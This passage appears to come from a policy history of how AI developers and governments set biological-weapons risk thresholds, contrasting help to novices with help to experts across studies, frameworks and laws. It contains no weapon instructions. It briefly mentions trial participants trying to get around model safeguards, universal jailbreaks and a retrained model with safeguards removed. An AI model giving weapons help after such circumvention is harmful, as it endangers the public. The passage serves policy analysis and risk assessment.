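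The extra cells are the most interesting part of the study for the question of novices, but also the weakest. The two cells with little knowledge of biology or language models produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans, even with a model's help. That suggests that a chatbot of 2023 could not replace a background in biology. But although the study brought a control group into this debate, it had no comparable cell with the internet alone, so the model may have helped these participants considerably from an even lower start, or not at all.

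The three language model specialists, who had no experience in biology either, got the highest score. They started late, and only four experts graded their plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put their score below that of the best main cell. According to the chat logs, they relied on careful reading of scientific papers rather than on the model. Their high score also casts some doubt on the view that only experts can plan such an attack.

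### OpenAI's trial of experts and students

OpenAI published a larger trial, with 100 participants, on 31 January 2024. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. In a supervised session of up to five hours, everyone answered written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. Experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

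Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. The average completeness score, which measured whether an answer included the necessary details, rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

That finding depended partly on a statistical correction. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some statistically significant differences by chance, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni method, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With five measures, five tasks and two groups, there would be 50 comparisons, each with a threshold of 0.1%. OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, with no correction.

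Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, thought the press had drawn far too much comfort from the trial and that a careful reading gave plenty of reason for concern. According to a forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, he complained that the company's statistical methods underestimated the effect. OpenAI had conceded much of this, noting that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects, and that ordinary significance tests guard against false alarms, whereas in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm. The strict correction is much better suited to supporting a claim that GPT-4 helps attackers than a claim that it is safe.

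The experts' gain in accuracy was about three and a half times the students', and their gain in completeness was twice as large. But OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and for security reasons gave the students the ordinary version. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or an error, compared with 1% of the experts', and some students spent a good part of their time trying to get around the safeguards. The students' smaller gain may reflect the safeguards as much as their lack of training, so the difference does not by itself show that a model becomes useful to experts before it becomes useful to novices.

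The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had planned, with a median age of 25, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts. The students were not laypeople, but they roughly matched OpenAI's later definition of a novice as someone with a basic technical background. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did as well as experts who had only the internet. Of the results from this period, this one is the closest to what a novice threshold describes, although it concerned written answers and the students' overall gain was small.

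OpenAI also found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice were "just a quick internet search away". Amodei had stressed the steps that a search could not explain, and both claims may be true of different parts of the work. Since biological attacks remain rare even though this material is available, OpenAI suspected that laboratory access and expertise were the greater obstacle. Critics of the deskilling argument had said much the same for years. If so, a model could greatly improve a novice's written answers without bringing an attack much nearer.

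### What the first frameworks could draw on

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before the results of any controlled study were available. It could draw on six months of its own research and on two public sources, the classroom exercise and Sandbrink's analysis. By the time OpenAI released its first framework in December, Gopal and colleagues had reported their hackathon, and RAND had described its study but did not yet have the results of the comparison. President Biden had also signed an executive order on AI that treated biological weapons as a danger to test for. Only Google DeepMind, which published its first framework in May 2024, could read both controlled studies beforehand.

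The first two companies set thresholds for help to novices when no published experiment had shown that a chatbot helped novices more than the internet did. Developers have good reason to write a threshold before any model reaches it, and the null results of January 2024 suggested that the models of 2023 had not reached these thresholds. The evidence gave less guidance on whether the stricter tier should cover help to novices or help to experts. The only trial to test both groups came after OpenAI had made its choice, and it gave the two groups different models.

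These results concern GPT-4, Llama 2 and other 2023 models, which developers have long since replaced, so they cannot support a claim that today's chatbots are harmless. RAND itself later published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues nearly the opposite, that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. In a later trial of computer-based biology tasks, novices answered about 5% correctly without a model and 17% with one, according to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, whose author stresses how low the second figure still is. Trials of novices working in a physical laboratory also came later.

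## From July 2023: non-experts in government AI policy

In October 2023 the US government referred to untrained attackers in an official definition of dangerous AI. The first frontier safety frameworks date from the same months, and some of their wording resembles the government's. Companies may have taken the idea of the novice attacker from official policy, officials may have taken it from companies, or both may have drawn on the same research. The dates and wording of the official texts help distinguish these possibilities.

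### From barriers to non-experts

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to test these models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, including how AI could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use".

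This wording leaves out nuclear weapons and doesn't specify an attacker. A barrier to entry implies someone outside the field, so the phrase fits novices better than practising weapons scientists, but it would also fit a chemist trying to work with viruses for the first time. The commitments required the companies only to give the risk "significant attention" in their testing, and set no level of capability at which the companies had to act.

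Amodei gave his Senate testimony four days later. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's first example of such a risk is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons.

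The order therefore specifies the attacker's skill and, loosely, the amount of help. But it does not define "non-expert", a term about as broad as Amazon's "non-subject matter expert", and it gives no baseline for judging whether a barrier has fallen "substantially". It is more precise about safeguards. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added protections against misuse, so the definition depends on the underlying capability. Gopal and colleagues had just shown why that matters with their retrained version of Llama 2.

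The phrase about non-experts had less legal effect than its place in the definition suggests. It was an example, so a model that helped only experts could also qualify if the danger was serious enough. The order's reporting duties applied, at least at first, to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company could therefore tell from its own records whether it had to report, without finding out what a non-expert could do with its model.

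### The G7 code and the Bletchley summit

The G7 group of wealthy democracies published its code of conduct on the day Biden signed the order, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The official text, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), offers voluntary guidance to developers of the most advanced systems. Its weapons clause closely follows the July commitments but adds nuclear weapons and refers to lower barriers "including for non-state actors".

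The G7 clause distinguishes terrorists from governments but not novices from experts, because a non-state actor can have any level of skill. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, was a non-state actor, and a trained virologist ran its biological work. The clause fairly clearly comes from the White House commitments, which Inflection and six other companies had made. Inflection's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the code as building on those commitments.

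Two days later, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The declaration they signed expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warns of serious, even catastrophic, harm. It doesn't mention attackers' training or how much a model might help them. One of the British government's background papers, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, was more specific, predicting that AI would let "less-sophisticated threat actors" carry out attacks they previously could not. It also listed tacit knowledge, equipment and components among the remaining barriers to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and judged that these barriers had been falling.

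### Guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute

The executive order also called for guidelines on testing dual-use models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Both drafts were voluntary, and both gave much more detail than the order on how a developer should think about attackers.

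The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) repeats the order's definition, including "non-experts", but does not tell developers to concentrate on them. It asks developers to list "threat profiles", each combining a type of attacker, a harmful task and the model capabilities that would help. They should then estimate how much the model would add to the other resources available to that attacker, including other AI models, so the baseline changes as those resources do, like Amazon's.

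The Institute also recommended that each developer decide what level of risk it would not accept, taking three effects into account: a model might make the harmful task cheaper, increase "the number of actors who could accomplish that task", or let a given attacker do it better or on a larger scale. Help to novices mostly increases the number of attackers, while help to experts mostly increases the scale and quality of attacks, and the draft gives neither effect priority.

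The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) leans further towards novices. A new appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests that developers might look in particular at how a model lowers barriers for "less sophisticated actors". Even so, novices are only one of the three non-state attackers it describes:

- an organised violent group with some funding and possibly access to laboratories
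- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a doctorate in a relevant field
- a lone actor or small group with limited expertise and resources

The appendix gives a reason why helping experts may matter less. It recommends judging a model's "counterfactual effect", meaning the risk the model adds to what an attacker could already do. Someone who can already make a known pathogen in a professional laboratory gains little from a model's instructions. That reasoning is weaker for novel agents, which the appendix also includes in its scenarios, because experts may not yet know how to make them.

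It also divides the obstacles to an attack into technical, operational and motivational barriers, two of which were familiar from the deskilling debate. Technical barriers include the need for tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which a model may reduce by giving detailed guidance. Operational barriers include equipment, money and suppliers' checks on customers. A model cannot provide a laboratory, although it might help someone manage with less. It could lower motivational barriers by making the work look more manageable, as Gopal and colleagues had argued, and by reducing the need for collaborators. The Institute cautioned that overcoming the technical barriers alone might have limited effect.

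Its advice on experiments addresses several weaknesses of the early studies. It recommends that researchers choose participants who resemble the attacker being studied, include expert control groups, and test participants' skill at the start instead of relying on self-reports. It also recommends measuring changes in confidence and motivation, and examining participants who do unusually well, since a small average gain can hide a few dangerous successes. The Institute expected government agencies to help with the threat profiles because they have information about real attackers that companies lack.

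### After the order

The second draft came out on 15 January 2025 (NIST, 2025). Five days later, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 (statutory note in CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). The order had given the term "non-experts" official standing, but by then the term had spread to company policy.

Trump returned to the subject in 2026 with Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order creates a category of "covered frontier models" and expands voluntary national security oversight of them without formal licensing. Binding law on catastrophic misuse has come mainly from the European Union and US states.

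The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a version of the "barriers to entry" phrase in its preamble and attributes the concern to "international approaches". In July 2025 the EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The safety chapter requires signatories to assess CBRN risks, including the risk that a model significantly lowers barriers for "malicious actors" or significantly increases the impact they can achieve. "Malicious" describes intent, so the chapter covers a novice and a state laboratory equally. It also covers both dangers Sandbrink distinguished, wider access and worse weapons, without ranking them.

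California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, specifies the quality of a model's help but not who receives it. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets a minimum level of casualties or damage and refers to a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

The law and the novice thresholds overlap a good deal, because expert-level assistance would be most useful to someone who has no expert to ask, but a model could fit one better than the other. A model whose advice was no better than a capable student's might meet a novice threshold without providing expert-level assistance, if that advice was enough to get a layperson past an obstacle. Another model might match a specialist on one difficult problem but be useless to anyone who could not do the rest of the work, which would fit the Californian wording better than a novice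 threshold.

The law also excludes risks from information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion serves as a baseline that, unlike the Institute's, does not change when rival models improve. California sets no capability threshold of its own, so a company can keep its novice tier and still comply.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, specified only the harm. It covered a model that caused or materially enabled the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, if at least 100 people were killed or seriously injured, or the damage reached a billion dollars. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that largely aligned it with California's law.

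### Which wording came first

The table below sets the official texts beside the companies' thresholds in order of date.

| Date | Text | Whom the model helps | Help or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Unspecified | Lower barriers to entry |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Unspecified | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Non-experts | Substantially lower barriers |
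| October 2023 | G7 code | Includes non-state actors | Lower barriers |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Unspecified | Serious or catastrophic harm |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework, High | Anyone with basic training in a related field, or experts making novel threats | Meaningfully better assistance, or enough for an expert to develop a novel threat |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | Non-experts with known threats, and separately experts with novel ones | Significant help towards severe harm |
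| July 2024 | U.S. AI Safety Institute, first draft | Non-experts, in the order's definition | Lower cost, more actors, greater scale or quality |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's revised policy | People with basic STEM backgrounds | Significant assistance |
| January 2025 | U.S. AI Safety Institute, second draft | Three types of non-state attacker | Lower technical, operational and motivational barriers |
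| April 2025 | OpenAI's revised framework, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful assistance |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act, as passed | Unspecified | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| July 2025 | EU code, safety chapter | Malicious actors | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Unspecified | Expert-level assistance, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

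Anthropic published its first policy about six weeks before the executive order, so the policy cannot have borrowed from the order. It could have drawn on the July commitments, which Anthropic had signed. The policy and the commitments both address the spread of dangerous abilities to more people, but neither specifies how much training those people have. Anthropic did not add a reference to a science graduate until October 2024.

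It is harder to tell whether the order influenced OpenAI's wording. OpenAI's framework appeared seven weeks after the order, which left time to borrow a phrase, but the company had announced four days before the order that it was preparing such a policy. Its phrase, "basic training in a related field", is also much narrower than "non-expert", and no public draft shows when OpenAI settled on it.

Google DeepMind's framework matches the order most closely, so it is the most likely of the company frameworks to have echoed the government. It used "non-expert" more than six months after the order did. But the shared word is weak evidence of borrowing, because it is an everyday term and both sides were reading the same studies. Researchers had already used it, including Soice and colleagues in June 2023. Google DeepMind also limited the term to known biological threats, a restriction that the order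 does not contain.

Most of the documented influence between companies and officials went from the companies to the officials. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft cites frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic, in recommending that developers document their threat profiles. The second draft cites Anthropic's 2024 revision and the OpenAI and RAND experiments. These citations show that officials knew of the companies' policies, but not that they took the idea of the novice from them, since the first draft takes "non-experts" directly from the order.

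At least one person had worked both with groups connected to the frameworks and in government. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR, the organisation that proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023. He was also a trustee of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. In April 2024, before the Institute released either draft, the US government appointed him the Institute's head of AI safety. He could plausibly have brought ideas from the frameworks into official guidance, but his career is not evidence that he wrote any particular passage.

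Even if the frameworks were shown to have borrowed their language from government policy, that would explain only their wording. The White House, the G7 and the EU did not put help to novices and help to experts in separate tiers, and the executive order had a single category for all dangerous models. The Institute came closest to ranking them in January 2025, after OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published thresholds for people with little training. California's different wording also did not lead OpenAI to redraw its novice threshold in its Frontier Governance Framework.

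## September 2023 to May 2024: the first thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic said the policy was influenced by a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were still developing, and by government proposals emerging in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Neither influence led Anthropic to specify how much training an attacker would have.

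A week later, ARC Evals (now METR) published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which uses biological weapons as its first example of a dangerous capability. METR argued that people with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon, and that future language models might make that expertise widely available by guiding would-be terrorists through the work. It cited Sandbrink and Esvelt on how models might lower such barriers, which is a documented link between biosecurity research and the design of these policies. A developer whose model could do this would need safeguards against both misuse and theft. METR offered the example as an illustration and did not suggest separate levels for users with different skills.

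### Anthropic's threshold without a novice

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, including Anthropic's Claude 2, and mostly required what the company already did. ASL-3 was the first level to require much more.

A model reached ASL-3 if access to it "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", whether by spreading dangerous abilities to more people, making attacks cheaper or enabling new kinds of attack. Catastrophic harm meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The baseline was the risk that already existed with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic did not restrict the threshold to either known or novel weapons, although it planned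 to work on biological ones first. A model could also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

Of the five parts of a threshold, Anthropic was least specific about whom the model helps. It expected that AI would first raise the risk "from use by non-state attackers", including terrorists, hackers and industrial spies. It excluded states and about ten groups with state-level resources or backing, and said it would consider them at higher levels. This definition depends on an attacker's backing rather than skill, so it covers a terrorist with a doctorate in virology as well as one who left school at 16. Industrial spies seem more relevant to the theft of model weights than to a rule about weapons, and Anthropic also used the term "non-state attackers" for the people its ASL-3 security had to keep out.

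Anthropic's other statements from that autumn were no more specific. The policy also referred to models "helping individuals" create threats, while the announcement mentioned misuse by "terrorists or state actors". At the Bletchley summit in November, Amodei described ASL-3 as the point at which models become "operationally useful" for catastrophic misuse (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Experts in each field were to judge when models reached that point.

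An attacker's skill still affected where the threshold lay. Anthropic's example of an ASL-2 model gave information about biological weapons that a search engine could not find, but "too unreliably to be useful in practice". Whether an unreliable answer is useful depends on who reads it. In Gopal and colleagues' hackathon, errors that greatly slowed the participants did not stop the researchers. The same model could therefore be ASL-2 if Anthropic had beginners in mind and ASL-3 if it had specialists in mind.

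Amodei had raised the threat of untrained attackers in the Senate two months earlier, so Anthropic's leaders had already thought about them. The policy suggests that the company left them out because it had not finished its analysis. According to an appendix, Anthropic would first establish "which actors, with what goals" might attempt which attacks with each type of weapon, then decide which capabilities would add too much to the danger, and finally design tests for those capabilities. For biology, it planned to do this through a written report and workshops with outside specialists. It acknowledged disagreement about every step, including "what threat models are right".

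Anthropic defined the safeguards more precisely than the threshold. Before training an ASL-3 model, it had to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely and theft by states expensive. Before deploying one, it had to have world-class experts try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from the model. It specified that these testers should not be students or people with only general expertise. It also suggested controlled experiments on people "with similar levels of expertise to real threat actors", which again left that level undecided.

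Anthropic also did not plan to order its higher levels by users' skill. It initially guessed that an ASL-4 model would be the main source of danger in some area of national security, or could cause millions of deaths if released without safeguards. A model would move up a level because the total risk had grown, whether the added risk came from beginners, experts or states.

Measuring risk against a baseline also drew criticism. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, objected in *Responsible Scaling* that Anthropic sometimes defined acceptable risk relative to the risk without AI instead of in absolute terms. Its example was the tentative ASL-4 standard, but the objection applies to ASL-3 as well. Doubling a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of catastrophe would add very little risk and doubling a 1 in 100 chance would add a great deal, but "substantially increase" could describe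 both.

### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, was the first of these policies to distinguish attackers by their training. OpenAI defined four levels of CBRN risk and gave a reason for each. The table lists help with known threats and help with novel threats separately, although OpenAI combined them in a single definition at the upper levels.

| Level | Help with existing types of threat | Help with novel threats | What OpenAI had to do |
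|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as textbooks and search engines | None specified | Nothing extra |
| Medium | Meaningful help to existing experts | None specified | Nothing extra before release |
| High | Meaningful help to anyone with basic training | An expert can develop a novel threat | Harden security, and withhold release until safeguards reduce the risk to Medium |
| Critical | Meaningful help to anyone at all | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Withhold further development until safeguards reduce the risk to High |

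A model would also be Critical if, once connected to the right equipment, it could carry out the whole process without human intervention.

In the column for existing types of threat, the level rises as the skill required of the attacker falls, from experts to people with "basic training in a relevant field" (OpenAI's example was an introductory undergraduate biology course) and then, at the highest level, to everyone. In the column for novel threats, the attacker is always an expert, and the level rises with the danger of what the expert can make. OpenAI thus put beginners with familiar weapons on the same level as experts with weak new ones.

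OpenAI explained its choices mostly in terms of "accessibility", meaning how many people could create a threat. It said that helping experts increased accessibility somewhat, but that the risk was limited because "experts already have significant domain expertise and reputation". The point about expertise resembles the U.S. AI Safety Institute's later advice to judge a model by its counterfactual effect. OpenAI did not explain why reputation mattered, but it may have meant that experts have careers to lose, or that colleagues and officials know who they are. The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest that reputation is not a reliable safeguard, if the FBI was right to attribute them to an established researcher at an army laboratory.

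OpenAI called help to people with basic training "a major increase in accessibility, which requires drastic action". It thought this especially true of biological and chemical weapons, because materials are less of an obstacle for them than for nuclear weapons. It did not estimate how many people would gain the ability or how many of them might use it. It treated a weak novel threat as High because an expert who could make one might soon make a catastrophic one, for which vaccines and other defences might not exist.

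OpenAI rated help to professionals as Medium in cybersecurity as well as biology, treating it as a lesser danger than making their skills unnecessary. In cybersecurity, a model was Medium if it made skilled operators more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed for important tasks. It was High if it could find and develop valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human intervention, which OpenAI said would make it useful to "actors of many skill levels".

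OpenAI's definitions left a gap between people with basic training and experts. A laboratory technician with a biology degree has more than basic training but may not be an "existing expert" in an advanced field. If a model could help the technician but not a student who had taken only an introductory course, it would not reach High under this part of the definition. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them.

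### Why Medium changed so little

OpenAI rated each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. The first rating determined how well the company had to protect the weights, and the second determined whether it could release the model. Under the framework, OpenAI could release a model rated Medium before safeguards without adding any, and did not have to give it the hardened security required for a model rated High.

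If a model's risk was High without safeguards, OpenAI had to reduce it "at most to 'medium' level" before release, and it suggested that limiting access to trusted users might be enough. OpenAI could therefore release a model that still gave experts meaningful help with known weapons after all its safeguards were in place. Help to experts had its own tier, Medium, but the lowest tier that required anything new was High, where help to beginners first appeared.

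A Medium rating could still serve as a warning to prepare. OpenAI planned to publish a scorecard of risk levels and to forecast how they would change, because safeguards such as better security take time to build. It also had to act if it expected a model to reach High, even before the model did. But the framework did not commit the company to any particular step when a model moved from Low to Medium.

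The sample tests show that OpenAI wanted to monitor both groups from the start. In an invented scorecard, a model was rated Low partly because neither biologists with doctorates nor undergraduates with some biology coursework did better on a written task with GPT and a search engine than with the search engine alone. The trial of experts and students that OpenAI published six weeks later had much the same design. So the company was gathering evidence about experts even though its rules would have required no new safeguards if GPT-4 had helped them.

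### Mowshowitz's objections

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, published one of the most detailed early readings in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* (2023). He was glad the framework existed and thought it better than he had expected. He called the CBRN thresholds "a bit of a mess", but did not think they were obviously too strict or too lax.

He saw little difference between High and Critical. He argued that a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of an introductory biology course in six months with GPT-4 and a digital textbook. He reasoned that a model that could help anyone with basic training could therefore soon help nearly anyone, so OpenAI should put both abilities on the same level. He made a similar argument about novel threats, guessing that a model able to help an expert make a weak one could also help a dedicated expert make a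 highly dangerous one. He saw only the ability to complete the whole process without people as a clearly separate step.

The argument about textbooks is persuasive if basic training means knowing what an introductory course teaches. It is weaker if the training matters because of time spent in a laboratory, which studying with a chatbot does not provide. But an introductory course provides little laboratory time either, so judging by the tacit-knowledge studies, the larger gap is probably between people who have taken the course or studied with a chatbot and people who have worked in a laboratory for years. OpenAI set no threshold at that gap for anyone short of an expert.

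Mowshowitz also objected to what OpenAI would allow just below the High threshold. He mostly agreed that a model exactly at Medium would be fine to release, even though such a model would help experts. But he did not accept that every model that fell short of High in internal tests was safe. On a scale where Medium is 2 and High is 3, OpenAI's rule treated a 2.9 the same as a 2.0, and he doubted that any small team of testers could find everything the public would later get a model to do. He wanted continuous scores instead of four categories.

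Anthropic partly addressed this problem by designing its tests to give a warning before a model reached ASL-3. It aimed for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, so that a model should not cross the whole margin between two tests. OpenAI promised to test more often, at every doubling, which Mowshowitz praised, but it did not specify a safety margin.

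Mowshowitz also reported harsher criticism from a biologist named Gunn, who had called OpenAI's proposed tests nonsense and thought that no scientist seemed to have contributed to them. Mowshowitz considered this somewhat unfair to a document meant only as an outline, but agreed that OpenAI had to deal with the ambiguities Gunn had found.

### Google DeepMind's amateurs and experts

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented it in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* as preparation for risks that future models might bring. The company said in a statement that these risks were "beyond the reach of present-day models" (quoted in Semafor, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*).

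Google DeepMind's framework (2024) contained two thresholds for biology. The first, "Bio amateur enablement level 1", covered models capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" in a way that could increase that person's ability to cause severe harm compared with other means. The second, "Bio expert enablement level 1", covered models capable of "significantly enabling an expert (i.e. PhD or above)" to create novel threats that might cause a high-severity incident.

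Google DeepMind gave separate reasons for its non-expert and expert thresholds. It argued that non-experts could not use many harmful agents because they did not know which ones were dangerous or how to obtain and misuse them. A language model that filled these "knowledge gaps" could leave society much more vulnerable to "malicious amateurs". This reasoning treats the barrier as mainly a lack of information, a view that Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had disputed for years. Google DeepMind did not mention practical skill. For experts, it was concerned that very few agents can cause exceptional harm, and that discovering more of them would make a very severe attack or accident more likely. Because it included accidents, which OpenAI's reasons did not, its expert threshold is also relevant to well-meaning scientists.

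Google DeepMind defined an expert but not a non-expert. On a literal reading, anyone without a doctorate is a non-expert, including a technician with a master's degree and 20 years in a virology laboratory. A model could then reach the amateur threshold by helping such technicians, whom OpenAI's definitions overlooked. The word "amateur" suggests, however, that Google DeepMind had someone less capable in mind.

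Google DeepMind's two biology thresholds, one for amateurs and one for experts, were both "level 1", and neither ranked above the other. The framework listed five grades of security, numbered 0 to 4, and four grades of protection for deployed models, numbered 0 to 3. They ranged from ordinary industry practice to measures that nobody yet knew how to build. Google DeepMind left the choice of grades for each biology threshold to future "mitigation plans", so nobody outside the company could tell which threshold, if either, would require stronger safeguards.

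Google DeepMind planned to run early-warning tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. A model that passed them would trigger a response plan. If suitable safeguards were not ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. It aimed to have this system in place by early 2025. The company was still considering whether to add chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to a later version of the framework, although it already tested its models for them.

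Critics noted that much was missing from DeepMind's framework. The day after its release, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, published *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*. A month later Mowshowitz was more forgiving. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), he wrote that even a very incomplete framework was far better than none, because critics could then see what a company planned and improve on it.

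### The same model under three policies

Applying all three texts to the same hypothetical models shows their differences most clearly. In each case below, the threat is biological and could cause mass casualties, and the model helps nobody less skilled than the person described. The entries follow the texts' literal wording, so the companies might have decided some cases differently.

| Whom the model helps, and with what | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
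|---|---|---|---|
| A virologist with a doctorate, with a known threat | ASL-3 if the added risk is substantial | Medium | No threshold |
| An experienced technician without a doctorate, with a known threat | ASL-3 if the added risk is substantial | Below High | Amateur threshold |
| A student who has taken one biology course, with a known threat | Probably ASL-3 | High | Amateur threshold |
| A person with no scientific training, with a known threat | Probably ASL-3 | Critical | Amateur threshold |
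| A virologist with a doctorate, with a novel threat | ASL-3 if the added risk is substantial | High or Critical | Expert threshold |

The companies came closest to agreeing about the student. All three would probably have treated a model that helped the student as a serious danger, although Anthropic never mentioned students and Google DeepMind had not chosen its safeguards. They differed most over helping the virologist create a known threat. OpenAI monitored such help but allowed it, Google DeepMind had no threshold for it, and Anthropic could have counted it towards ASL-3 if it made a catastrophe much more likely.

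In 2023, only OpenAI's text set a level specifically for people with little training, and that level also covered experts with novel threats. None of the three policies had the arrangement that later became standard, in which help to novices with known threats is the lowest tier requiring safeguards and more dangerous help to experts or states ranks above it. OpenAI's policy was the closest, and in 2025 the company adopted that arrangement by dropping Medium, moving novel threats out of High and no longer reserving a higher level for complete laypeople. Anthropic had to specify the attacker's level of skill, and Google DeepMind had to decide what its thresholds required.

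In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to manage severe risks from their models, and those without a detailed policy needed an example to follow. According to METR, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies.

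## The argument from the number of potential attackers

The main reason developers and their advisers gave for starting safeguards at help to novices was that there are so many novices. OpenAI had hinted at this reason in 2023, when it ranked threats partly by how many people could create them. Few people know how to make a biological weapon, but far more might manage it with enough help. If a model let even a tiny fraction of these novices succeed, it could add more attacks than a model that made every expert somewhat more capable.

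### How Karnofsky and Anthropic put it

In September 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of frontier safety frameworks, set out the reasoning in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He noted that only a small percentage of people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and that even fewer also want to. If a model could replace a human expert adviser, anyone who wanted to develop such a weapon would gain the expertise, "greatly multiplying the number of people" able to use one. For scale, he cited congressional testimony that gave the same estimate as Esvelt's, about 30,000 people, but noted that others might think it too high.

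Esvelt had counted trained scientists as potential attackers, and Karnofsky extended the pool to almost anyone with a college education. The attacker he describes has perhaps $50,000 and six months but no deep expertise. Karnofsky considers a model dangerous when it gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then set no minimum chance of success.

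Anthropic gave the same reason a month later, when it rewrote its weapons threshold to refer to people with basic technical backgrounds. It wrote that help at this level could "greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause such damage, and that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". The second point matters because more attackers would not mean more harm if defenders gained just as much. Anthropic was less sure of the balance in cybersecurity, partly because the same skills might help defenders, and it set no threshold there. It did not estimate the number of new attackers.

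Anthropic also used the argument to justify leaving some attackers out of its security standard. ASL-3 security did not have to stop states that specifically target the company, because Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that a model at this level "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". In May 2025 it also excluded sophisticated insiders. It explained that its novice scenarios involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any question, was more likely than theft to lead to this. It therefore reasoned that the few employees who might be able to steal a model would not change the risk much.

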